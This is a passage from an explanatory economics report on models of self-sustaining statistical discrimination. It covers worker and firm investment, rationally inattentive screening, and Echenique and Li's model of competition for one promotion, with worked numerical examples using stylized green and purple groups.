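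Green workers therefore have good reason to resist change. Employers have no financial reason to push for it, because competition drives their profits to zero in every equilibrium of this model. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, employers would earn far more if purple workers moved to the better equilibrium.

Moro and Norman also use the model to explain why a favored group might want discrimination written into law. The smaller the favored group, the fewer qualified workers there are for the complex job, and the more each one adds to output. If the group is small enough, firms profit from giving the complex job to purple workers who pass the test, even though few of them are qualified. Purple workers then have a reason to invest, and complete segregation breaks down. In the example, this happens once green workers, the favored group, make up less than about 21% of the workforce. A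 small favored group gains the most per person from keeping the complex job to itself, but it can do so only with a law like those of apartheid. By the same logic, segregation should become harder to sustain as unskilled work becomes less important to the economy, though Moro and Norman say this idea needs much more work.

If a market has more than one possible equilibrium, a wage gap might shrink because the market has moved from one to another. Moro (2003), in *The Effect Of Statistical Discrimination On Black-White Wage Inequality*, tested this by estimating a model with several equilibria and working out which one the American economy was in. He found that a change of equilibrium could not explain the decline in wage inequality between black and white workers. If the model is right, the decline must have come from changes in underlying conditions, such as technology or the cost of acquiring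 skills.

### When firms have to invest too

In Craig and Fryer's *Complementary Bias* (2017), firms can invest as well as workers. A firm can invest in becoming a place where members of a particular group can do well, for example by offering flexible hours to women or setting up support networks for minority workers. Workers can't be certain whether a firm has done this, just as firms can't be certain who has skills, so they use a signal about the firm to decide whether to apply. Craig and Fryer assume that working for a firm that hasn't invested is worse than not working there, since otherwise workers would have no reason to be selective about where they apply.

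The return to a worker's investment looks much as it did in Coate and Loury's model:

[F_u(s) − F_q(s)] · v(d)

The difference is that the job's fixed value *w* is replaced by v(d), the expected value of a job offer when workers believe that a share *d* of firms have invested. The smaller workers believe this share to be, the less an offer is worth to them and the less they gain by acquiring skills. A firm's return on making itself suitable for a group is the product of the group's share of the workforce, the increase in the chance that a member applies, and the profit the firm expects from an applicant. Firms with a low opinion of a group's skills expect less profit from its applicants, so they have less reason to invest.

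If firms' investment is held fixed, Craig and Fryer's model reduces to Coate and Loury's. When workers and firms can both adjust, pessimism on either side discourages investment by both. Craig and Fryer prove that if investing is costly for everyone and no signal is conclusive, there is always a stable equilibrium in which neither workers nor firms invest.

### How workers' beliefs can keep the gap alive

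Craig and Fryer illustrate this with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned racial discrimination in employment. They imagine that employers responded by abandoning their low expectations of Black workers, but that these workers, after decades of open exclusion, still expected firms to be hostile. The change in employers' beliefs would end the discrimination in Coate and Loury's model, but might have no effect in Craig and Fryer's.

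To see why, we can reverse the example from the start of the report. Suppose employers now believe that half of purple workers are qualified, the same as for green workers, and are willing to hire any who pass the test. But purple workers believe that only a fifth of firms are suitable for them. Three in four suitable firms make a good impression on candidates, as does one in four of the others. By the same calculation as before, a firm that makes a good impression has only a 43% chance of being suitable. If a bad workplace harms a worker as much as a good one benefits them, purple workers won't apply.

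Purple workers then gain nothing from skills that would get them hired, so only the fifth who would invest for its own sake do so. Firms gain nothing by adapting to people who don't apply, so the only suitable firms are those that would have been suitable anyway. If these make up a fifth of all firms, purple workers were right about firms. But employers were too optimistic about purple workers, and they lower their expectations again once they discover this.

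Craig and Fryer assume that each generation responds to what the previous one actually did. They don't explain how employers find this out, which isn't obvious if no purple workers apply. But the gap doesn't depend on this assumption. It would remain even if employers kept their good opinion of purple workers forever, as long as no purple workers applied. Someone who checked only how firms treated their applicants would find nothing wrong.

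Workers could also be mistaken about firms. Craig and Fryer mention a 2009 model by Filippin in which minority workers wrongly believe that employers are biased. They put in little effort, so they don't get promoted and never find out that more effort would have helped. Similarly, an employer who never hires from a group never learns that it has good workers.

A revised version of Craig and Fryer's paper (2018) adds an example from Silicon Valley. Employers there may discount women's skills, and women who could become software engineers may discount employers' promises to offer flexible work and address sexual harassment. If both are true, changing only one side's beliefs may not be enough.

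The evidence for this mechanism is only suggestive. Craig and Fryer point to pharmacy, where new technology and reorganized work made jobs more flexible, and women's participation and relative pay rose. But more flexible jobs could attract women even if nobody's beliefs about skills or workplaces had changed. They also compare training programs. Job Corps, which involves employers very little, raised participants' earnings by about 4% a year after the program. Year Up, which combines training with a six-month internship and also teaches employers how to work with disadvantaged young people, raised earnings by about 30% over two years. Both figures come from randomized evaluations, but the programs differ in many other ways, as Craig and Fryer acknowledge.

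### The disadvantage of being few

In Craig and Fryer's model, small groups also face a disadvantage unrelated to their skills or to anyone's beliefs about them. Suppose that adapting a workplace to a group costs a firm $10,000 and brings in $200 for each member of the group in the local workforce. The firm will adapt to a group of 60 but not to a group of 40. Fewer firms therefore adapt to the smaller group, so its members gain less by acquiring skills. Two groups of different sizes can't invest in skills at the same rate unless that rate is zero.

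This applies only to fixed costs. Craig and Fryer find that the size of the group does not matter if a firm pays the cost separately for each person it hires, as it might for individual equipment or a more flexible schedule. The disadvantage should be greatest for changes a firm has to make for everyone or not at all, such as redesigning a building or changing its culture.

### Reluctance to go first

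In Craig and Fryer's basic model, as in Coate and Loury's, green workers have no reason to object if purple workers do better. Firms and purple workers would both gain from the better equilibrium. Yet employers who say they can't find qualified purple workers can be right, as can purple workers who say that acquiring skills isn't worth it with such employers.

Neither employers nor workers gain by investing alone. In the example above, a firm that paid to become suitable for purple workers would still attract none, because even a good impression of the firm would not persuade them to apply. A purple worker who acquired the skill would still find no firm worth applying to. Craig and Fryer show that a policy that directly changes only one decision, such as employers' hiring standard, cannot move the market out of the equilibrium without investment. They suggest that the government insure both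 sides' investments, a proposal we discuss in the section on quotas and other remedies.

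## When the employer decides how closely to examine each candidate

In the models so far, every candidate takes the same test and the employer gets the result without spending time or money. Real employers choose how much to find out. In Onuchic's examples, they can skim a résumé, or they can read it carefully, call previous employers and have many people interview the applicant. They may learn a candidate's group at the start, from the name on the application. A low opinion of the group can then affect both how closely they examine the candidate and how they judge what they find.

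### What information costs

Economists often model this choice with *rational inattention*, a theory that Christopher Sims introduced in papers published in 1998 and 2003. People can learn as much as they like, but greater accuracy takes more effort, so they learn only as much as is worth the effort. Dean (2017), in *Rational Inattention*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy a used car, who gets better information about its quality the more attention they give it.

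The *attention cost* in Sims's theory depends on how much uncertainty the examination removes. *Complexity Aversion* (2024) describes it as the expected difference between uncertainty before and after learning. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. If a share *p* of a group is qualified, the entropy of one candidate's status, in bits, is:

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is one bit when a candidate is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified, and zero when the employer is certain which. An examination's *mutual information* is the average amount by which it reduces entropy.

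Suppose half of a group is qualified, and an interview leaves the employer 80% sure that a candidate is qualified or 80% sure that the candidate is not. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.72, so the interview provides 0.28 bits of information. If each bit costs 0.5, the interview costs 0.14. As before, a qualified hire earns the employer 1 and an unqualified one loses 1. Without the interview, the employer breaks even whether it hires or not. With it, the employer hires the half who seem qualified and earns 0.6 on each of them. That is 0.3 per candidate interviewed, or 0.16 after the cost of the interview. Finding out for certain would earn 0.5 per candidate but also cost 0.5, so the employer would only break even.

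### Why employers don't examine when they are nearly sure

Information is valuable only if it might change the decision. If 5% of a group is qualified, an employer who knows nothing more will reject everyone. Knowing for certain who is qualified would let it hire the one candidate in 20 worth hiring, for a gain of 0.05 per candidate. If 95% is qualified, the employer will hire everyone, and certainty would prevent one bad hire in 20, which is also worth 0.05 per candidate. Certainty costs less when the employer is already nearly sure, because there is less uncertainty to remove, but the cost falls more slowly than the benefit. In both cases the cost is about 0.14, nearly three times the benefit.

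The employer could buy a less thorough examination instead. It needs only a recommendation to hire or reject, because further detail would cost money without changing the decision, as *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* explains for a similar problem. At a price of 0.5 per bit, the best examination leaves the employer 80% sure that the candidates it hires are qualified and 80% sure that those it rejects are not. These percentages depend on the price, not on the employer's initial belief. If the employer initially believes that 60% of a group is qualified, two thirds of the group's candidates get a recommendation to hire and one third get a recommendation to reject.

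An employer that thinks 20% or fewer of a group are qualified rejects the whole group without examining anyone, because being more certain isn't worth the effort. If it thinks 80% or more are qualified, it hires everyone without examining them.

### How candidates respond

Fosgerau, Sethi and Weibull (2023), in *Equilibrium Screening and Categorical Inequality*, model a screener who decides how carefully to examine candidates from each group, and candidates who decide how much effort to put into acquiring skills. The candidates' effort depends on what they stand to gain from being examined. There is typically more than one equilibrium, and the screener can treat identical people from different groups differently.

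We can replace the free test in the earlier example with this kind of examination. The job is still worth 1, and investing still costs nothing for 20% of each group, 0.4 for the middle 40% and 0.9 for the rest. Information costs 0.5 per bit.

| Share employers believe qualified | Information bought per candidate (bits) | Qualified candidates hired | Unqualified candidates hired | Return | Share who invest |
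|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 20% |
| 25% | 0.09 | 27% | 2% | 0.24 | 20% |
| 35% | 0.21 | 57% | 8% | 0.49 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.28 | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 60% |
| 60% | 0.25 | 89% | 33% | 0.56 | 60% |
| 80% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 20% |

The second column shows how the employer responds to the share of candidates who are qualified. Screening is most intense when half of the group is qualified and stops at 20% and 80%. The last column shows how candidates respond to the screening. More accurate screening makes qualified candidates more likely to get the job and unqualified ones less likely, so more people invest.

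Employers' beliefs are correct at 20% and at 60%. In the first case, they don't examine purple candidates, who therefore gain nothing by investing. In the second, they examine green candidates fairly closely, and those with the middle cost find investing worthwhile. Both equilibria are stable, and the tipping point between them is at about 30%. Fosgerau (2018) described the same pattern in *Screening with rational inattention*, a talk on an early version of the model, which typically had one equilibrium of high effort on both sides and one of low effort.

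As with the free test, too much confidence in a group can end its success. Here this happens once employers believe that more than about 70% of the group is qualified, because they then examine its candidates too little.

A group can fall into this kind of trap even if there is no other group to compare it with. In *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Labor Market Disparities*, Bonfiglioli and Gancia study a labor market where effort raises both workers' average ability and the differences between them. When workers make little effort, their abilities are too similar for screening to be worth its cost, so firms don't select the best workers and effort does little to help anyone find a good job. With more effort, abilities differ enough for firms to screen, and effort then improves workers' chances of getting a good job.

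### Who gets the closer look

In a 2016 model by Bartoš and colleagues, which Onuchic summarizes, closer examination can help or hurt a group's candidates, depending on how selective the job is. In a *cherry-picking market*, the employer would reject both groups if it learned nothing more. It examines the group with the better reputation more closely, and so misses more good candidates from the other group. In a *lemon-dropping market*, the employer would accept both groups if it learned nothing more. It examines the group with the worse reputation more closely, and so catches more of that group's unqualified candidates. In both markets, the employer's choice of whom to examine more closely widens the hiring gap between the groups. Bartoš and colleagues also found this pattern in field experiments, which a later section describes.

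With the prices above, suppose 30% of one group and 40% of another are qualified. Employers hire 44% of the qualified candidates from the first group and 67% of those from the second. If 60% and 70% are qualified instead, employers hire 33% of the unqualified candidates from the first group and 56% of those from the second.

Bartoš and colleagues take candidates' quality as given. If candidates can invest in skills, the two markets have opposite effects on the less trusted group. In the selective market, employers examine this group less closely, so its members gain less from skills, which tends to preserve the gap. In the unselective market, employers examine the group more closely, which gives its members a return of 0.56, compared with 0.40 for the more trusted group, and so more reason to invest. Self-sustaining discrimination is therefore more likely in jobs for which employers would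 reject a purple candidate they knew nothing else about.

### When the groups do differ

The groups in these examples have been identical. An earlier version of Fosgerau, Sethi and Weibull's paper, *Costly Screening and Categorical Inequality*, also lets groups differ in how much it costs to screen them, how much bias they face and how much their members have to spend to acquire skills, so that one model can cover statistical discrimination, prejudice and social capital (the advantages people get from their social contacts). We can introduce each of these differences into the example in turn.

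If information about a group costs less than about 0.36 per bit, employers examine its candidates closely enough to get the middle 40% to invest, even if they initially believe that only 20% of the group is qualified, so the bad equilibrium disappears. If information costs more than about 0.68 per bit, employers examine candidates so loosely that the good equilibrium disappears. Two identical groups can end up with 20% and 60% of their members qualified only if the price is between these two values.

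Suppose the price is 0.5 for green candidates and 0.7 for purple ones. The purple group then cannot stay at 60%, no matter how well employers think of it at first, because its return there would be only 0.39. Social contacts could produce such a difference, since an employer can ask a trusted employee about a friend who has applied but has to investigate a stranger from scratch. Cornell and Welch (1996), cited in *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination*, traced differences in what employers know about groups to shared language, culture and social connections.

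**Prejudice.** Suppose every employer dislikes hiring a purple worker as much as losing 0.2. If 60% of purple candidates are qualified, employers hire 78% of the qualified ones, compared with 89% of qualified green candidates. They also hire fewer unqualified purple candidates, so the return to investing for purple candidates, 0.60, is slightly higher than for green candidates. The purple group can therefore remain 60% qualified, even though its qualified members are hired less often.

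Even so, this prejudice makes the purple group's position less secure, because it raises the tipping point from 30% to about 41%. If bad schools temporarily reduced the qualified share to 35% in both groups, the green group would recover and the purple group would fall to 20%. If employers' dislike were equivalent to a loss of 0.5, the return at 60% would fall just below 0.4, and the purple group could not stay at 60%. Mild prejudice can thus leave a disproportionately large gap in skills, but only if something else first pushes the group below the tipping point.

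**The cost of skills.** When 20% of purple candidates are qualified, their return on training is zero, so a subsidy that cut the middle group's cost from 0.4 to 0.1 would not lead anyone to invest. If the program instead made training free for 11 of every 100 purple candidates, all from the middle group, the qualified share would rise to 31%. Employers would then begin to examine purple candidates, the return would rise to 0.42, and the other 29 candidates in the middle group would invest without help. Fully subsidizing a few candidates therefore works better here than partly subsidizing everyone. This is less true with the free test in the earlier example, where the return at 20% was 0.32 and a smaller subsidy for everyone could be enough.

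### A check with a fixed price

*Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* points out that when the cost of information is measured by entropy, information is free for an employer who is already certain, because there is no uncertainty left to remove. If employers were sure that nobody in a group had invested, they could, at no cost, find the one person who had. Real interviews take just as long when the interviewer expects to learn nothing, so it is worth checking whether the argument still works when examining a candidate has a fixed cost.

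Suppose employers still have the free test from the earlier example, but can also pay 0.2 for a full check that shows for certain whether a candidate is qualified. They choose whom to check by group alone, before seeing any test results, and can check at most one in five candidates from each group.

With the free test alone, an employer earns *p*² per candidate, which is the 0.36 for green candidates and 0.04 for purple ones that we found earlier. If it knew who was qualified, it would hire exactly those candidates and earn *p*. A check is therefore worth:

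p − p² = p(1 − p)

This value is highest when half of the group is qualified and falls to zero when the employer is already certain whether a candidate is qualified. It is the variance of a trait that a share *p* of people have, so screening is worthwhile when candidates differ enough, as in Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model.

| | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| Share qualified | 60% | 20% |
| Value of a check | 0.24 | 0.16 |
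| Share checked | 20% | 0% |
| Return with the test alone | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Return with the checks employers choose | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Share who invest | 60% | 20% |

Employers gain 0.04 from each check on a green candidate and would lose 0.04 on each purple one, so they check only green candidates. A checked candidate gets the job if qualified and not otherwise, so investing is worth the full value of the job to them. Green candidates don't know in advance whether they will be checked, so their return from investing is four fifths of 0.48 plus one fifth of 1, or about 0.58. That is enough for the middle 40%, who have a cost of 0.4, but not for those with a cost of 0.9. Purple candidates' return is still 0.32. Both groups therefore invest as they did before, and employers' beliefs about both remain correct.

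If employers checked a fifth of purple candidates, and candidates knew it, their return on investing in skills would rise to 0.456. The middle 40% would then invest, and the group would leave the bad equilibrium. Checking would at first cost employers a net 0.008 per purple candidate, but it would eventually help raise their earnings from each one from 0.04 to at least 0.36. However, an individual employer has no more reason to pay for this than to lower its standard alone. A later section discusses whether someone else could do the checking.

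The limit of one in five also matters, because examination can sustain high investment only while some candidates remain unqualified. If employers could check every green candidate, the return would be 1 and everyone would invest, including those with a cost of 0.9. With no unqualified candidates left to find, employers would stop checking, and most candidates would then stop investing.

The order of events matters even more, because an employer who has seen the test results knows which candidates are borderline. A purple candidate with a result of 0.8 has an even chance of being qualified, so checking that candidate is worth 0.5, far more than it costs. If employers could wait for the results and then check the fifth of purple candidates they were least sure about, the purple return would rise to about 0.61, and the bad equilibrium would disappear. The example therefore fits employers who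 decide whom to interview after little more than a glance at the name, and fits less well where everyone takes a cheap test first and employers then investigate the close cases.

### How this differs from a fixed test

With a fixed test, a low opinion of purple candidates affects only the standard they have to meet. When employers choose how closely to examine each candidate, it can also affect how much they learn about purple candidates. This explains why employers have less accurate information about one group, a question Phelps's theory left open. In the example, the same check is available for both groups at the same price, but employers' judgments are still less accurate for qualified purple candidates than for qualified green ones. Somebody who noticed this difference might wrongly conclude that purple candidates are harder to assess.

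Providing a better test is therefore not enough if employers can choose when to use it. If the price of a check fell from 0.2 to 0.17, employers would still not check purple candidates, and the gap would remain. If it fell to 0.15, they would check a fifth of them, which would be enough to get the middle 40% to invest and could end the discrimination.

Letting employers choose whom to examine also makes discrimination possible over a wider range of costs. With the fixed test, the groups could remain at 20% and 60% only if the middle cost was between 0.32 and 0.48. With the checks, the upper limit rises to 0.58. The purple children whose bad schools raised their middle cost to 0.55 would therefore have kept investing if employers had been checking a fifth of the group. The checks can protect a group with a good reputation from a temporary setback, but they do not help a group that has already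 lost its good reputation.

All of this assumes that employers choose sensibly how much to learn. People do seem to adjust their attention roughly as the theory predicts. In the experiments of *Attention constraints and learning in categories*, participants focused more on information about the whole category when individuals differed little and when time was short. But *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025) found that evaluators who acquire too little information can discriminate more even if they give both groups equal attention, a pattern that was hard to reconcile with rational choice in its experiment.

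Employers would still prefer the better equilibrium. With information at 0.5 per bit, they earn about 0.28 per green candidate after paying for the examination, and nothing from purple candidates. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* makes the point more generally. If an employer deals with each candidate separately, as in the models of Coate and Loury and of Fosgerau and colleagues, one way of treating a candidate is almost always the most profitable, so the employer would do best to treat two identical groups that way. An employer can profit from treating the groups differently if their members compete for the same promotion.

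## When candidates compete for one promotion and attention is scarce

In Coate and Loury's model, and in the screening model of Fosgerau and colleagues, an employer can give the good job to every candidate worth hiring. Promotions are often more limited. A firm that needs one new manager has to choose between its candidates, so how closely it examines one of them depends on what it expects of the other. In *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination*, the economists Federico Echenique and Anqi Li show that such an employer can earn more by discriminating than by treating identical workers alike. It might therefore prefer to keep discriminating, whereas Coate and Loury's employers would leave the bad equilibrium if they could.

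### Two workers and one promotion

An employer must promote either a green worker or a purple one. Before the promotion, each worker decides whether to invest in skills at cost *C*. A worker who invests is productive with probability p_H < 1, and one who doesn't is productive with a lower probability, p_L > 0. The promotion is worth 1 to either worker. The employer gains 1 by promoting a productive worker and nothing by promoting an unproductive one.

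The employer can't see the workers' investments or productivity, but it can acquire information about them. As in the previous section, the cost depends on how much uncertainty the information removes. This cost is now λ per *nat*, a unit of about 1.44 bits, so 0.3 per nat is about 0.21 per bit. Workers can't see how closely the employer examines them, which is common when bosses judge performance subjectively, so they have to guess. In equilibrium, their guesses are correct.

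### How the employer compares the workers

The employer needs to know only which worker is more productive. Either the green worker is, the purple worker is, or they tie because both are productive or neither is. As with separate screening, the employer acquires only a recommendation, in this case about which worker to promote.

In 2015, Matějka and McKay showed how to find the best recommendation in problems of this kind. In a tie, the odds that the green worker gets the promotion are the odds implied by that worker's average chance across all three cases. These odds are multiplied by *k* if the green worker is better and divided by *k* if the purple worker is better. The number *k* is e^(1/λ), where λ measures how hard it is to pay attention, so *k* is larger when paying attention is easier. When λ is 0.3, *k* is about 28.

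If the employer expects both workers to invest, or neither, it has no reason to favor either one, and the average odds are even. Each worker then wins half of the ties, and the better worker gets the promotion with probability *k*/(*k* + 1), or about 97%.

Now suppose the employer expects only the green worker to invest. In Echenique and Li's example, p_H is 0.8 and p_L is 0.6. The green worker is then better 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.4), the purple worker is better 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.2), and they tie in the remaining 56%.

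Because ties leave the odds alone, the green worker's chance in a tie equals the green worker's average chance. The cases above the average must therefore balance the cases below it. Let *X* be how much the green worker's chance rises from a tie to being better, and *Y* how much it falls from a tie to being worse. Then:

0.32 · X = 0.12 · Y

So *Y* is 8/3 times as large as *X*. If *A* is the probability that the green worker is better and *B* the probability that the purple worker is, combining this balance with the rule for the odds gives the green worker's average chance:

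average chance = (k · A − B) / [(k − 1) · (A + B)]

In the example this is 74.4%, or odds of about 2.9 to 1. The table compares the resulting rule with the even-handed one.

| | Green better | Tie | Purple better |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often this happens if only green invests | 32% | 56% | 12% |
| Green's chance of promotion under the tilted rule | 98.8% | 74.4% | 9.4% |
| Green's chance of promotion under the even-handed rule | 96.6% | 50% | 3.4% |

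The tilted rule hurts the purple worker mainly in ties, when the employer doesn't care who gets the promotion. Under this rule, the employer also passes over a better purple worker slightly more often, but a better green worker less often, which makes up for it. Under either rule, the employer promotes a productive worker about 90.5% of the time, compared with 80% if it always promoted the green worker and 92% if it knew everything. Favoring the green worker therefore doesn't reduce output, and it takes less attention (0.058, versus 0.066 for the even-handed rule) because a recommendation that usually favors the same worker is more predictable and so requires less information to produce.

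If attention cost more than about 1.02, the employer would simply promote the green worker without examining anyone.

### Why only one of them invests

Under the tilted rule, the two workers gain different amounts from investing. The purple worker's rival is productive 80% of the time. In those cases, the purple worker's success only turns a defeat into a tie, which the green worker usually wins, so it raises the purple worker's chance of promotion by 24 percentage points. In the other 20% of cases, success turns a tie into a win and raises the chance by 65 points. The average gain from success is 32.5 points. Investing makes success 20 points more likely, so it raises the purple worker's chance of promotion by 6.5 points.

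The green worker faces a rival who is productive 60% of the time. When the rival is productive, the green worker's success turns a defeat into a tie, which raises the green worker's chance of promotion by 65 percentage points because the green worker wins most ties. When the rival is unproductive, success turns a tie into a win, which adds only 24 points. The average gain is 48.8 points, so investing raises the green worker's chance of promotion by 9.8 points.

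So if investing costs between 6.5% and 9.8% of the promotion's value, only the green worker invests. This is what the employer expected, and its tilted examination remains the best response. Echenique and Li report the purple worker's gain as 8.1 points, but their formula gives 6.5, so unequal investment is possible over a wider range of costs than they state.

In general, the returns when only the green worker invests are:

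green: (p_H − p_L) · [(1 − p_L) · X + p_L · Y]

purple: (p_H − p_L) · [p_H · X + (1 − p_H) · Y]

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

difference = (p_H − p_L) · (p_H + p_L − 1) · (Y − X)

*Y* is larger than *X* because the green worker is better more often than the purple worker. So the green worker gains more from investing only if p_H and p_L add up to more than 1. Suppose instead that 40% of those who invest succeed and 20% of those who don't. A successful purple worker would usually face an unsuccessful rival and win outright, while a successful green worker would usually just turn a likely win into a nearly certain one. The purple worker would have more reason to invest, so the employer's expectations would be wrong. The argument therefore applies better to jobs that most people do well than to searches for rare talent.

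### When discrimination is possible and when it pays

Another example shows the effect of making attention more or less scarce. Suppose investing raises a worker's chance of being productive from 75% to 80% and costs 2% of the promotion's value. The worker then invests if doing so raises their chance of promotion by at least 2 percentage points.

| Attention cost (λ) | Each worker's return if treated alike | Green's return if only green invests | Purple's return if only green invests | Possible equilibria |
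|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.33 points | 2.49 points | 2.12 points | Both invest |
| 0.40 | 2.12 points | 2.25 points | 1.92 points | Both invest, or only one does |
| 0.48 | 1.95 points | 2.06 points | 1.76 points | Neither invests, or only one does |
| 0.60 | 1.71 points | 1.78 points | 1.52 points | Neither invests |

Discrimination is possible only when the employer's attention is moderately scarce. When attention is plentiful, the employer notices good work so reliably that the purple worker would invest even if the employer favored the green one. When it is very scarce, the employer notices so little that even a favored worker wouldn't invest.

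Echenique and Li's first theorem says that this pattern is general, provided that p_H and p_L add up to more than 1 and investing is cheap enough. An impartial equilibrium always exists. Both workers invest in it if attention costs less than a certain threshold, and neither does if attention costs more. At the threshold, the return under equal treatment just covers the cost:

(p_H − p_L) · (k − 1) / [2 · (k + 1)] = C

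A discriminatory equilibrium exists only if the attention cost lies between a lower and an upper limit. In the example, the limits are about 0.363 and 0.504, and the threshold is about 0.455. Since the workers are identical, every such equilibrium has a mirror image in which the employer favors the purple worker instead.

By the second theorem, the discriminatory equilibrium is the employer's most profitable one whenever the attention cost is above the threshold but not above the upper limit. Such costs exist here because the threshold is below the upper limit.

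At a price of 0.48, for example, equal treatment would give each worker a return of 1.95 points, slightly too little for either to invest. Favoring the green worker raises that worker's return to 2.06 points and lowers the purple worker's to 1.76. The total incentive is slightly smaller, but the green worker now invests. As a result, the employer promotes a productive worker 91.1% of the time, up from 89.6%. It also spends less on attention, 0.056 instead of 0.062, because it no longer has to choose between two workers with equal prospects. Its net payoff rises from 0.834 to 0.855.

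The employer would earn still more, 0.872, if both workers invested. But if it expected both to invest, it would examine them equally, and at this price neither would find investing worthwhile. So the employer prefers discrimination only to a situation in which nobody invests. At a price of 0.40, equal treatment can get both workers to invest, and the employer earns 0.881 when they do, compared with 0.865 under discrimination.

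The version of the paper published in 2025 in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* lists three conditions for discrimination to be the employer's favorite equilibrium: attention costs are intermediate, investment costs are low, and investments are likely to succeed. These conditions can be quite restrictive. If workers succeed 80% of the time when they invest and 75% when they don't, all three hold only if investing costs between about 1.2% and 2.3% of the promotion's value. With the same 80% rate for workers who invest, the conditions can all hold only if those who don't invest succeed more than about 65% of the time, which means investing must raise the success rate by less than about 15 percentage points.

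The earlier example, with success rates of 60% and 80%, therefore shows that discrimination can sustain itself, but not that the employer would want it to. The example would satisfy the conditions only if investing cost less than about 7.3% of the promotion's value. At that cost and a price of 0.3, both workers would invest under equal treatment, and the employer would earn 0.897 instead of 0.847.

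Echenique and Li limit the cost of investing so that any discrimination in the model comes from the cost of attention. Suppose investing cost 8% in the earlier example. The purple worker still wouldn't invest, even if attention were almost free. The employer would almost always recognize a better worker but would settle about 73% of ties in the green worker's favor, because even a tiny attention cost makes it worthwhile to fall back on the usual choice. The purple worker would then gain only 7.3 points by investing.

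It is also unclear how much the employer's preference matters. Echenique and Li focus on the employer's favorite equilibrium because they have in mind an employer powerful enough to influence which equilibrium occurs. But the employer in their main model can't commit in advance to a way of examining workers. If both workers expect equal treatment, they will make the same choice, and equal treatment will be the employer's best response. The employer's profit therefore better explains why a firm might leave an existing imbalance alone than how the imbalance began.

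### Who gains and who loses

The table shows what the employer and the workers get in each equilibrium of the second example. The workers' figures are their chances of promotion minus the cost of any investment.

| Attention cost | Who invests | Employer | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Both | 0.881 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| 0.40 | Only green | 0.865 | 0.564 | 0.416 |
| 0.48 | Neither | 0.834 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
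| 0.48 | Only green | 0.855 | 0.572 | 0.408 |

Discrimination is always the best outcome for green workers and the worst for purple workers. The employer does better under equal treatment when attention is plentiful enough for both workers to invest under it, and better under discrimination when it isn't. A proposition in the 2024 version of the paper reverses these two cases, but the diagram in the 2023 version shows them correctly.

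That diagram also shows that the two workers' combined interests always conflict with the employer's. Because there is only one promotion, the workers can't gain as a pair by investing. Their combined payoff is 1.00 if neither invests, 0.98 if one does and 0.96 if both do. The employer benefits from their investments and gives up nothing in return. Echenique and Li conclude that whether ending discrimination would benefit society depends on how much weight one gives to the employer's profit and to each worker's welfare.

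Purple workers can be worse off here than in Coate and Loury's model, where nobody benefits from discrimination. When attention is fairly expensive, the employer and the green worker both stand to lose from equal treatment. Within the discriminatory equilibrium, the green worker also benefits when attention becomes slightly more expensive, because the employer then relies more on its usual choice. As the price of attention rises from 0.40 to 0.48, the green worker's chance of promotion rises from 58.4% to 59.2%.

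### Cheaper attention and debiasing programs

Psychologists have long argued that people fall back on stereotypes when they are short of attention. Many organizations therefore train managers to slow down and go through the facts before they evaluate somebody. Echenique and Li mention similar measures outside hiring. Police in Oakland, California, no longer follow suspects into backyards or blind alleys, and have instructions to step back and call for backup instead. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, asks users who report suspicious activity to describe it in detail.

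In the model, such measures lower the cost of attention, and their effect depends on where the organization starts and how far the cost falls. In the second example, if the cost is 0.60, neither worker invests and each has a 50% chance of promotion. If a training program lowers the cost to 0.48, a discriminatory equilibrium becomes possible, and the employer prefers it, although the purple worker's chance would fall to 41%. If the cost falls further, to 0.40, equal treatment could get both workers to invest, and the employer would prefer that. But the discriminatory equilibrium would still be possible, so a firm already in it might stay there. Discrimination would have to end only if the cost fell below about 0.363.

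Echenique and Li suggest that this could explain why evaluations of debiasing programs have had mixed results. They cite a 2020 review in which the psychologists Greenwald and Lai concluded that there was not yet convincing peer-reviewed evidence that people can intercept their implicit biases using their own mental resources. Echenique and Li think limited attention could still cause bias, since a program that makes attention take somewhat less effort can either increase or reduce discrimination.

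Their explanation is possible, but the mixed results do little to support it, because programs that had no effect on how carefully managers evaluate people would also have disappointing results. To test the model, researchers would need to measure how much a program changed managers' attention, and preferably compare weak and strong versions of it in similar firms. The model implies that making it much easier for managers to attend closely to candidates could help in a firm where making it slightly easier did harm.

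This pattern also doesn't require competition between workers. In the previous section, employers examined each candidate separately, and two identical groups could still end up unequal only when information was neither very easy nor very hard to get. Competition adds the possibility that the employer profits from the inequality. A firm might then have little interest in making its training program work.

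### Stereotyped jobs

Echenique and Li extend the model to explain why men and women often do different work, even within the same firm. Suppose a firm has two kinds of task, which come up equally often but never at the same time. Each kind requires its own skill, and workers can invest in both skills, one or neither. Whenever a task comes up, the employer chooses a worker to do it.

In a *specialized* equilibrium, each worker invests in a different skill. The employer comes to associate one task with green workers and the other with purple workers, and favors each worker for the matching task. Workers then have more reason to learn the skill the employer favors them for, so the stereotype becomes accurate even though neither group had a special talent for either task.

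We can adapt the second example by setting the cost of each skill at 1% of the value of being given a task, half the earlier cost because each task comes up only half the time. At an attention cost of 0.48, neither worker would invest in either skill under equal treatment. In the specialized equilibrium, each worker gets 59% of the tasks in their own specialty and 41% of the others. Each does half of all the work, so they earn the same if the two tasks pay the same, and a comparison of their pay alone would show no sign of discrimination. The employer again earns 0.855 instead of 0.834, while each worker is slightly worse off than if neither had invested, because they bear the cost of learning the skill.

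If one task pays 10% more than the other, equal treatment at the same attention cost would lead both workers to learn only the better-paid skill. The employer would earn about 0.853, still slightly less than under specialization. In the specialized equilibrium where the green worker learns the better-paid skill, the purple worker earns about 2% less.

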